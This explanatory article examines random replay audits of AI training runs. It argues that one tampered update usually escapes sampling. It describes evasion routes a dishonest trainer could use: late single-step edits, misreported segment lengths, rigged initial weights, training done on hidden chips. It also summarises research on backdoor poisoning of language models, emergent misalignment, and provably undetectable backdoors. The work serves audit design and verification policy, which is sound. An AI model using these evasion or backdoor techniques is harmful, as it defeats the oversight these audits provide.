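# Spot-checking AI training runs, and why one dishonest update can escape

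## How a training run is recorded and re-run

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, many thousands of times. Each adjustment uses a small batch of data and starts from the result of the previous one. Someone who has only the final weights generally cannot work out which data and procedure produced them. A spot-check audit is one way to address this problem. The party that runs the training, the trainer, saves intermediate states. A second party, the auditor (many papers write "verifier"), picks some stretches of the run at random, repeats the computation and compares the results with the saved states.

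Suppose an auditor repeats 1% of a run in this way and everything matches. A trainer who cut corners throughout would almost certainly have failed. But a trainer who altered a single step and computed the rest honestly would probably pass, because the altered step is probably in the 99% that nobody repeated. The model may still be affected by the tampering even though every repeated step matches.

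Part of the demand for such audits comes from organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance, which often take an existing open model and train it further on their own data. Because the hardware is expensive, many hire an outside provider. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider may skip work to save money, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A backdoored model can still score well on benchmarks, so running them on the returned model may not reveal the problem. Scientists have a related problem with one another's results. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) considers a researcher who trains on forbidden data, tampers with the updates, or stops early and makes up the rest of the record.

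Governments would be the most demanding users, because states that agreed to limit AI development would each want evidence that the others were complying. The *Summary* (2026) of possible mechanisms by MIRI, a nonprofit that favours such limits, includes logging what AI chips do and re-running a fraction of that work on hardware both sides trust. The longer study behind it, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), argues that partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run, because the operator hands over the whole transcript. That seems right for properties that show in every step, such as the model's architecture, but it is too optimistic for properties that a single step can violate.

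Interest in verifying AI training has grown this year. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo has a stake in this because it builds verification hardware. Among other claims, it wants to make it possible to check that training follows agreed code and data. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could turn shared commitments into concrete claims that each can check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) had already argued that verification would be useful to consumers and domestic regulators.

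### A training step as a function

An auditor can repeat part of a run because a training step is an ordinary function: the same inputs give the same output. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, wrote it as a map from weights and a batch to new weights. With the optimizer (the update rule) written out, it becomes

$$(W_{t+1}, Z_{t+1}) = T(W_t, Z_t, B_t)$$

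Here $W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the next batch, and $Z_t$ for the optimizer state, meaning whatever the update rule carries over from earlier steps. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, carries over nothing. It computes the gradient $g_t$, which gives the change in the average error on the batch for a small change in each weight, and moves the weights a little way against it:

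$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each weight update. Adam, a very common update rule, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. An auditor who has the weights but not these averages will compute a different next step, even if the trainer was honest.

The function $T$ also depends on settings that the formula leaves out, such as the learning-rate schedule, the numerical precision, and the seeds for the pseudo-random number generators. When all of these are fixed, the step is deterministic, apart from rounding.

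$T$ uses only the current state, so how the trainer arrived at $W_t$ does not affect what happens next. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes this property by calling training a Markov process. It lets an auditor start in the middle of a run, but the auditor then accepts a starting state that includes the effects of whatever happened earlier.

### Why auditors replay short segments

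Training the model again and comparing the two results cannot verify the first run if the second begins from different random weights. As Nguyen and colleagues note, two honest runs of the same procedure then end at different weights, and both are valid.

Even if the trainer publishes the initial weights, the order of the batches and every setting, a long run will still come out differently the second time. Computer arithmetic rounds, and chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so each step contains a tiny error that carries into the next. To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 passes through its data, about 78,000 steps, then repeated the training from the same initial weights with the same batches. Over a single step, the repeat differed from the original by about 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained models.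 Over the whole run, the difference grew to about 0.96 of that distance.

Forcing the software to use only deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error to about 0.57, which is still useless for an audit. It also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A larger network, ResNet-50, showed no such reduction in error. Restarting from a saved state before the errors could build up did work. Saving the weights once per pass through the data, every 390 steps, gave a smaller error than deterministic operations had given over the full run, without affecting speed or accuracy.

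Auditors check a run in segments, which are blocks of consecutive steps between two saved states. To replay a segment, the auditor loads the first state, runs the steps and compares the result with the second state. Shorter segments keep the rounding error small but require more saved states. Nguyen and colleagues used segments of 50 steps. Su and colleagues used up to 2,000, which cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000 compared with saving every step. Longer segments take longer to replay and may force the auditor to tolerate larger differences.

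### Checkpoints, hashes and the Merkle root

A checkpoint is a saved state that an auditor can start from. It must contain everything needed to resume training: the weights, the optimizer state, the random seeds or the current state of the random number generator, and the position in the data. Authors often call these "weight checkpoints" for short, but Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that they should also include the optimizer state when training uses an optimizer like Adam. If the training code randomly crops or flips images, the checkpoint must also include the state of that process.

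Checkpoints take a lot of storage. In 2020 Berghoff estimated half a gigabyte for the weights of a large network, so a thousand checkpoints would take half a terabyte, not counting the optimizer state. Shavit expects each checkpoint of a large model to take terabytes, so a thousand would take petabytes. Nobody wants to publish that much data, and most trainers would not want rivals to see it anyway. But if the trainer keeps the checkpoints, the auditor needs some assurance that the trainer will not rewrite them when the audit begins.

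A trainer can commit to a checkpoint without showing it by publishing its hash, a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A Merkle root does the same for a whole list of files with a single hash. Take four checkpoints, $C_0$ to $C_3$, and write $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two strings end to end.

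- Hash each checkpoint: $h_0 = H(C_0)$, and likewise $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$.
- Hash the results in pairs: $h_{01} = H(h_0 \| h_1)$ and $h_{23} = H(h_2 \| h_3)$.
- Hash the two results together: $R = H(h_{01} \| h_{23})$. This is the Merkle root.

The trainer publishes only $R$. If the auditor later demands $C_2$, the trainer hands it over together with $h_3$ and $h_{01}$. The auditor hashes $C_2$ to get $h_2$, combines that with $h_3$ to get $h_{23}$, combines $h_{01}$ with $h_{23}$, and checks that the result equals $R$. A substitute for $C_2$ would produce a different result. The other three checkpoints stay private. Each doubling of the number of checkpoints adds one hash to the proof, so ten hashes are enough for about a thousand checkpoints.

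Berghoff has the trainer sign the root digitally, so that no third party can replace it. Su and colleagues hash each item together with its position in the list, which stops a trainer from passing off one checkpoint as another. Where the data are secret, as they would be between states, Shavit proposes that the trainer first report only hashes and later open the files inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The replay happens there, and only the verdict leaves the cluster.

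The root makes the record permanent, but a trainer can commit to a false checkpoint as easily as to a real one, and only replay can expose the false one.

### From partial verification to Proof-of-Learning

Berghoff, of the German Federal Office for Information Security, published the first of these proposals in May 2020. It addresses poisoning, where an attacker adds specially made examples to the training data to manipulate the model. In the complete version, the trainer puts the network's set-up, the initial weights, the hashes of the data and the order of the batches into a hash tree, and the auditor repeats the entire training. Berghoff expected this to take too much computation in many cases, and it would also require the trainer to disclose all the data. In the partial version, the trainer adds checkpoints to the tree, and the auditor repeats only some of the transitions between them,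 without the trainer knowing in advance which ones.

Berghoff stressed that even a complete verification shows only that the trainer used the data named in the record. Those data could still be harmful.

A year later Jia and colleagues arrived at a similar design from a different problem, which was how to prove that you trained a model when somebody else claims it. They called the result Proof-of-Learning. During training, the trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and notes which data points went into each batch, along with signatures of those data and the settings in force. The trainer then encrypts this log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The auditor first checks the initial weights: either they look like a random draw from the distribution the trainer named, or they come with a proof of their own. After that the auditor replays some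 segments (those with the largest weight changes, in the original version) and accepts each one if

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $W'_{t+k}$ is the replayed result, $W_{t+k}$ the recorded one, $d$ a measure of distance and $\delta$ the tolerance, the largest difference the auditor will put down to rounding.

In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a plain-language account, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) explain why such a log should count as evidence of work. The rounding errors that spoil whole-run comparison also make the intermediate states impossible to guess in advance, so a party that holds a consistent sequence of them has presumably done the training. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers weakened this argument by showing that a forger can construct logs that pass the check with less computation than honest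 training requires.

An audit also faces a different opponent than Proof-of-Learning, which was designed to catch someone who holds another party's finished model and wants to fake a training history for it with little compute. In an audit, the suspect is the trainer, who did run the training, knows the true record, and may (as Shavit warns about states) be willing to use twice the compute of honest training to hide a violation. Shavit judged this the harder problem and left a provably secure, efficient solution to future work. The later proposals still log checkpoints and replay the training between some of them. For instance, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes replay between randomly sampled pairs of adjacent checkpoints among its options for states.

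### An audit of 100,000 steps

For example, in a run of 100,000 steps, the trainer might save a checkpoint at the start and after every 100 steps, which gives 1,001 checkpoints and 1,000 segments, and publish the Merkle root. Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, so each segment begins where the previous one ended. The last checkpoint has to be the model the trainer delivers. Su and colleagues build both conditions into their protocol. Nguyen and colleagues leave them to a future implementation, and acknowledge that without them a scientist could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another.

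The auditor draws 10 segments at random and issues a challenge, which is a demand that the trainer open them for replay. Suppose one is segment 413, which covers steps 41,201 to 41,300. The trainer hands over the checkpoints from the start and end of the segment, the batches used in between, and the hashes that link this data to the published commitments. The auditor checks the hashes, loads the first checkpoint, runs 100 steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Replaying all 10 segments covers 1,000 steps, an audit rate of 1%.

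Suppose further that the trainer tampered only with step 70,050, which lies in segment 701. If the auditor replays that segment, the result will differ from the recorded checkpoint, and the trainer fails if the difference exceeds the tolerance. The other 999 segments pass. This includes the 299 after segment 701, even though they start from weights affected by the tampering, because the auditor loads those weights from the record and the later steps are correct. Only one of the 1,000 segments can therefore reveal the tampering, and 10 random draws have a 1% chance of including it. In the much shorter runs of Nguyen and colleagues, the corresponding figure was between 1.5% and 12%.

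Berghoff noted this in 2020 but thought the harm might be limited, because an attacker who falsifies very few segments can use only a few poisoned examples, perhaps too few to have any effect. But Berghoff also saw that an attacker could get around this limit, because the trainer reports the number of steps in each segment. A segment reported as 100 steps may contain thousands, with a large amount of poisoned data, and the auditor cannot be sure of the number without replaying that segment.

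## Which cheats need many steps and which need only one

A much smaller run shows how the steps after a tampered one can still pass. In this run, a model with a single weight trains for five steps. Each batch holds one target number, and the update rule moves the weight halfway towards it, which is stochastic gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of one half. The weight starts at 0 and the targets are 8, 6, 3, 8 and 2, so an honest trainer records weights of 4, 5, 4, 6 and 4.

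Now suppose the trainer computes steps 1 and 2 honestly, records 12 instead of 4 as the result of step 3, and carries on honestly from there. An auditor who replays all five steps finds the following:

| Step | Recorded start | Target | Replay gives | Recorded end | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | **no** |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 | yes |
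| 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | yes |

Step 4 passes the check because a step that starts at 12 should end at 10. The delivered model has a weight of 6, but an honest run would have ended at 4.

In a real run, the trainer follows the declared rule $T$ at every step except one, step $s$, and there records

$$W_{s+1} = T(W_s, Z_s, B_s) + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever change the trainer wants to make.

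The trainer can arrive at $\Delta$ in any way. The false step counts as one update in the record, but the trainer may have spent days training a copy of the model on secret data and then saved the result as if one ordinary batch had produced it. Berghoff warns of the same problem in segments that contain more steps than reported. The number of false steps therefore determines how likely a random sample is to include one, but it is a poor measure of how much work went into the cheat.

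*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) treats a backdoor planted in a single step as the worst case. In its setup, a client has one cloud provider train a model, has other providers repeat some stretches of the training, and looks for results that stand out. In the image-classification tests, half of the providers planted backdoors, and the method identified 99.6% of those. But that figure applies only to stretches that the client sent out. If a provider can plant a working backdoor in a single step, the chance of catching it can be no higher than the share of steps that the client has repeated.

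### Cheats that need many steps

A spread cheat affects a substantial share of the steps. Skipping work to save money is an example, because the saving grows with the number of steps skipped. In the run of 100,000 steps, skipping one step saves 0.001% of the cost, which is too little to justify the risk. To save 20%, the trainer has to skip 20,000 steps. Even if these are packed into as few segments as possible, they make 200 of the 1,000 segments false, and an auditor who checks 10 at random will probably find at least one of them.

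Training on forbidden data for many steps is also a spread cheat if the trainer does it within the declared run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* lists properties an inspector might want to check, such as whether a language model's training text contains code for cyberattacks, or what fraction of the steps use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A trainer who breaks such a rule usually wants a more capable model, which tends to take many batches.

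Hiding a large amount of compute is harder to classify, because a trainer could run the extra training on undeclared chips and copy the result into the declared run at one step. The record would then contain only one false step, even though the cheat took months. An auditor is much more likely to find this cheat by checking random chips than by checking random segments of the record, provided the auditor knows where the chips are, because the hidden training kept many of them busy for a long time. The same is true if the trainer secretly trains on forbidden data outside the declared run.

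### How little data a backdoor needs

A concentrated cheat affects only one step or a few. Planting a backdoor may be one, because it takes little data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data.

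Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

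Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, gave similar results. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make one backdoor work more than 80% of the time.

Souly and colleagues mainly consider an outsider who plants documents on the public web. As Berghoff pointed out, replay cannot show that the declared data are harmless. It is useful instead against a trainer who declares clean batches but trains on something else.

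### Whether one batch is enough

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models trained in batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Each batch holds about 2.1 million tokens, so 250 documents totalling 420,000 tokens would fill only a fifth of one batch.

The poisoned examples would fit in one training step, but they might not work. The researchers trained a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights for 100 more steps, trying to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They put poisoned examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and the examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of those batches. Success again depended mostly on the total number of poisoned examples, but the model needed more of them when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs several successive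 updates on poisoned data, but they leave this for others to investigate.

The researchers also tried batches of only poisoned examples. The backdoor worked well after about four of them, whether they came early, halfway or late in training. Four batches hold 4,096 examples, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents. None of the experiments shows a reliable backdoor after one batch. The curve they fitted to their Pythia results gives a success rate of roughly 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four, if its variable counts batches.

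An audit that picks segments of 100 steps at random is about as likely to pick a segment containing a four-step cheat as one containing a one-step cheat, because four consecutive steps normally fall within the same segment. A trainer who writes altered weights into the record does not need any single batch to produce them.

### Small changes to the weights

Research on emergent misalignment also suggests that a narrow change can have broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked about unrelated topics. The effect largely disappears if the same code is labelled as material for a security course.

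The experiments suggest that a disposition toward broad misalignment exists in the model before fine-tuning, as a small set of directions in its internal activity. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The researchers also found a link between the first fine-tuning step and the later misalignment. This makes a one-step cheat more plausible, but it does not show that one ordinary step is enough to produce the misalignment.

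*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines a 2025 finding that a "rank-1 adapter" can cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two vectors, so changing a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix means choosing 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This simple change can still be large, because the set-up multiplies it by a large factor. *An Emergent Mirage* also questions how robust the misalignment effect is, using a model with 14 billion weights and three successive rounds of fine-tuning.

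### Whether later training removes the change

Honest steps after a false one may undo its effect. In the five-step example, the weight is 8 too high after step 3, 4 too high after step 4 and 2 too high at the end, so a few more steps would have made the error negligible. Large networks can also lose what later training does not reinforce, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues rely on this for partial protection against one-step backdoors.

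The evidence from language models is mixed. Souly and colleagues trained a Pythia model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its training, followed by 995 clean ones. The backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly, and still worked to some extent at the end. In other tests, with at least 1,700 clean steps, backdoors that all began almost perfect faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned data. They compared only three arrangements and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

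Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, many clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour was faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But this method requires some idea of what the hidden behaviour is. Souly and colleagues also cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived standard safety training, particularly in the larger models.

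A trainer can make a tampered step more likely to affect the final model by choosing a late one. In the scheme of Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, the provider cannot aim for the end because it does not know how long the client will continue training, but a trainer who runs the whole job can. In a run of 100,000 steps, tampering with step 70,050 leaves 29,950 honest steps that may weaken the change, while tampering with step 99,990 leaves only ten. An auditor would be sensible to always replay the last few segments as well as the randomly drawn ones, though a trainer who expects this can tamper a little earlier.

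The trainer has other advantages over an outsider who poisons documents. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and Souly and colleagues found that poisoned data had little effect on fine-tuning when the rate was low. A low rate does not limit a trainer who alters the weights directly. The trainer also knows which batches come next and can privately check whether a change survives them. So the experiments on poisoned data probably understate how long a trainer could make a planted behaviour last.

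A change strong enough to survive later training may cause an unusually large jump between two checkpoints, which the auditor can look for. This is why some proposals limit the size of an update.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Testing the finished model instead of checking its training steps can miss a dishonest update. On eight standard benchmarks, the Pythia model with five poisoned batches scored within one percentage point of the clean one. Specialised detectors look for features of known attacks. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues showed that by changing one training setting, a dishonest trainer could get about half of its backdoored image classifiers past Neural Cleanse, a widely studied detector.

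Better detectors might help, but there are proven limits on what they can detect. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a backdoor and some random noise to the weights of an existing image classifier. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the result from the same classifier with only noise added, assuming that the statistical problem of sparse PCA detection is as hard as it seems. Such an edit would fit into one recorded step, but replaying that step would expose it, since an honest update adds no such noise.

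Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove something stronger for a narrower class of networks. Their result holds even if the auditor can read every weight and has unlimited computing power. It depends on three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It turns $n$ input numbers into a smaller number $m$, and training never changes it.
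- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The dishonest trainer generates the first layer together with a secret pattern $z$. Adding $z$ to any input hardly changes the network's output, which might help an attacker who knows $z$ get something past a security system. Without $z$, finding two different inputs with nearly the same output in this way is infeasible if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers assume.

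Whatever test the auditor applies to the finished network, its ability to distinguish the two cases has a limit:

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{backdoor}] - \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The limit helps the attacker only if the first layer greatly compresses its input. Bogdanov and colleagues' small demonstration uses a network for pictures of clothing, whose first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. That gives $\sqrt{256/784} \approx 0.57$, so the theorem guarantees little there, and the researchers leave the exact value for later work. Standard language models do not meet the theorem's conditions, because training changes their first layer too. The theorem still rules out a general test that would find every backdoor in every kind of network.

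Replay would not catch this backdoor either, because none of the training steps are false. The trainer cheats only when drawing the random numbers for the first layer, and computes every later weight update honestly. Proof-of-Learning lets an auditor accept initial weights that look like a random draw from the declared distribution, as these would. To rule out this cheat, the auditor needs a say in choosing the random numbers from which training starts.

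### What agreements on AI would need to check

Much of what states might agree on concerns totals, such as total training compute. Current rules for advanced AI mostly apply above a threshold of training compute, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) adds that enforcement relies on companies' reports about themselves.

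Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* was an early proposal for checking such reports. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and their owner would keep records of the training that produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. This method is suited to catching large violations, because a large run occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months and leaves traces on many of them.

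Shavit says that the system does not cover small-scale training or the fine-tuning of existing models, and that untracked older chips limit how small a run inspectors can detect. A single step is far smaller than any run the proposal is meant to detect. If a run of 100,000 steps takes 100 days, each step takes about 86 seconds.

Recent proposals for slowing AI development also concern totals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their compute, auditors to check the figures, and companies to use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. In a longer version, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be good enough for a cap of this kind, but in a run of 100,000 steps, 6% would be 6,000 steps.

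Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI research need verified disclosures of how compute is allocated, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. These disclosures are also the main defence against a trainer who prepares a change elsewhere and copies it into the declared run. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the amount of training compute, or the split of compute between training and use, reveals too little to rule out covert development.

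Another option is to ban all training for a time and check that data centres only run finished models (inference). *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) reports growing interest in working on this first, and cites the policy plan *AI 2040* as an example. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to the inference-only approach, but does not reject it.

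*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a few measures, such as wiping chips' memory every few minutes, would probably make training with current methods infeasible. Developers might need a year or more to get around them. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because the verification tools are not ready, and that such tools would later allow them to reopen. Inference is also hard to check. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring or controlling it and found none adequate against a highly capable state. Spot checks would also remain part of the system. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on random samples from records that the operator has committed to in advance.

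An inference-only agreement would make later tampering easier to define. If data centres may run only approved models, auditors can compare the weights in use with a fixed, approved set, and any difference is a violation. But if whoever trained an approved model tampered with one step before the agreement began, the approved weights already include the effects of that tampering, and the model will pass every check on inference.

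## How many steps must be replayed to catch a cheat

Suppose a trainer divides a run into $K$ segments, and $d$ of them are bad, meaning they contain at least one false step. The auditor picks $q$ different segments at random and replays them. For simplicity, assume that every bad segment fails its replay, every honest one passes, and the trainer cannot predict which segments the auditor will pick. The cheat then escapes only if all $q$ replayed segments are honest.

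### The chance of missing every bad segment

The auditor's first pick is honest with probability $(K-d)/K$. That leaves $K-1$ segments, of which $K-d-1$ are honest, so the next pick is honest with probability $(K-d-1)/(K-1)$. Multiplying these probabilities for all $q$ picks gives

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \frac{K-d}{K}\cdot\frac{K-d-1}{K-1}\cdots\frac{K-d-q+1}{K-q+1} = \binom{K-d}{q}\Big/\binom{K}{q}$$

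The symbol $\binom{K}{q}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $q$ segments out of $K$. The formula therefore divides the number of samples that avoid every bad segment by the total number of possible samples.

The fractions get smaller with each pick, because the honest segments run out while the bad ones stay in the pool. Replacing every fraction with the first one gives a simpler upper limit:

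$$P_{\text{miss}} \le \left(1-\frac{d}{K}\right)^q$$

This limit is close to the exact value when the auditor replays a small part of the run. If 100 of 1,000 segments are bad and the auditor picks 10, the limit gives a 34.9% chance of missing the cheat, and the exact chance is 34.7%.

Berghoff derived the same product and worked through an example with 2,500 segments, five of them falsified. The auditor replays 50, the square root of the total, and misses the attack about 90% of the time. When an auditor replays $\sqrt{K}$ of $K$ segments, the chance of including any particular one is only $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 2% in this example and falls as runs get longer.

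An auditor can also decide about each segment separately, replaying it with probability $p$. Each bad segment then escapes with probability $1-p$, so

$$P_{\text{miss}} = (1-p)^d$$

With 1,000 segments and $p = 1\%$, the auditor replays 10 segments on average, and usually between about 4 and 16. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this method for a future version of their framework, because knowing the early picks would not help a trainer predict the later ones. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies it to individual steps. Their system records a fingerprint of the model at every step and replays each step with a fixed probability, 1% in their tests.

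### What it costs to catch one bad segment

When only one segment is bad, almost everything in the exact formula cancels. For 10 picks out of 1,000,

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \frac{999}{1000}\cdot\frac{998}{999}\cdots\frac{990}{991} = \frac{990}{1000}$$

The chance of catching the cheat is therefore $q/K$, the share of the run that the auditor replays. A 95% chance requires replaying 95% of the run, which saves little work compared with replaying all of it.

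Changing the length of the segments does not improve the chance of catching a single dishonest step. An auditor with enough compute to replay 1,000 of the 100,000 steps could choose one segment of 1,000 steps, 10 segments of 100, or 1,000 separate steps at random. Each choice has a 1% chance of including a particular step.

Segment length does matter if the trainer makes many false steps in a row. Suppose 100 consecutive false steps fill exactly one segment. An auditor who replays 10 segments of 100 steps has a 1% chance of finding them, but an auditor who replays 1,000 separate steps has a 63% chance, for the same amount of computation. But the trainer would have to save a checkpoint after every step, which takes 100 times as much storage. And a trainer who knows that the auditor replays separate steps has a reason to put the whole change into a single step.

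The table applies the exact formula to the run of 1,000 segments.

| Bad segments | Chance that 10 replays catch the cheat | Replays for a 95% chance | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 89% | 14 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 65% | 29 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 258 | 25.8% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 777 | 77.7% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 950 | 95% |

When a cheat is spread across many segments, the number of replays needed to catch it depends on the proportion of bad segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If 10% of the segments are bad, 29 replays give a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 1,000 segments or a million. Spot-checking a very long run can therefore take very little compute. If only one segment is bad, the number of replays needed grows in proportion to the length of the run, so an auditor would have to replay 950,000 of a million segments for the same 95% chance.

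The simpler upper limit becomes misleading towards the bottom of the table. For 10 bad segments, it gives 299 replays instead of 258. For one bad segment, it gives 2,995, about three times as many segments as the run contains, because it doesn't account for the auditor never picking the same segment twice. When there are few bad segments, a better limit is $(1-q/K)^d$, which is exact for $d = 1$.

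Replaying more segments also makes an honest trainer more likely to fail. Su and colleagues calculate this risk with the same formula, but instead of bad segments they count honest ones that would fail because of rounding errors. If a run has 1,000 segments and one would fail this way, an auditor who replays 10 segments will wrongly reject the run 1% of the time, rising to 95% for an auditor who replays 950 to catch a single bad segment. Catching a one-step cheat therefore requires a much more reliable comparison than catching one spread over many steps.

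### A test with fabricated runs

Nguyen and colleagues put the formula to a practical test with their framework, SciCheck. The researchers trained three kinds of small network:

- a multi-layer perceptron, a simple network of fully connected layers, which separated signal from background in particle-physics data
- a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, which told cats from dogs
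- an autoencoder, which learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits

Each network came in three sizes, with between about 100,000 and 500,000 weights, and was trained for 25 passes through its data. In the fabricated runs, a dishonest scientist trained for only the first 90%, 70% or 50% of the steps and made up the rest of the record. For every skipped stretch, the scientist submitted the last real checkpoint as both the start and the end. There were 45 fabricated runs for each combination of network type and fabricated share, 405 in total.

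The auditor replayed 10 segments of 50 steps from each run. To judge a segment, the auditor measured the distance between the replayed end and the recorded end, and divided it by the distance that the replay had moved the weights:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w}_{\text{end}} - w_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}_{\text{end}} - w_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

Here $\hat{w}_{\text{end}}$ stands for the replayed weights, and $w_{\text{start}}$ and $w_{\text{end}}$ for the recorded ones. In a completely fabricated segment the recorded weights never change, so $w_{\text{end}}$ equals $w_{\text{start}}$ and the error is exactly 1. The tolerance was normally ten times the largest error the auditor found when replaying segments of a separate honest run. The tolerance never exceeded 0.84, so every such fabricated segment failed if the auditor replayed it.

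If a share $s$ of the segments is fabricated, a run should pass with a probability of at most $(1-s)^{10}$. The results were close to this:

| Share fabricated | Predicted pass rate (at most) | Measured pass rate, by network type |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The largest gap was for the convolutional network at 10%, where 22 of the 45 runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the auditor picked no segment with fabricated steps. The exact formula gives a 30% chance of this for a run of 83 segments, but it happened in 47% of the runs. If the picks in different runs were independent, a rate at least that high would occur about 1% of the time. Still, the researchers compared nine combinations, so one unusual result is not strong evidence against the formula.

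The remaining run passed for a different reason. The auditor did pick a segment with fabricated steps, but the scientist had stopped training partway through it. The first 35 of its 50 steps were real, so its error was 0.58 instead of 1, below that network's tolerance of 0.65. Only 30% of the steps were missing, but if successive updates pointed in unrelated directions, those steps would account for about $\sqrt{15/50} \approx 0.55$ of the total movement, close to the measured error. The tolerance was so loose because graphics chips do not compute convolutions in exactly the same way each time.

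This case breaks the assumption that every bad segment fails its replay. If a bad segment fails with probability $r$, the upper limit becomes

$$P_{\text{miss}} \le \left(1-\frac{r\,d}{K}\right)^q$$

and the chance of catching one bad segment falls from $q/K$ to $r\,q/K$. Even a complete replay then catches a single bad segment with a probability of only $r$.

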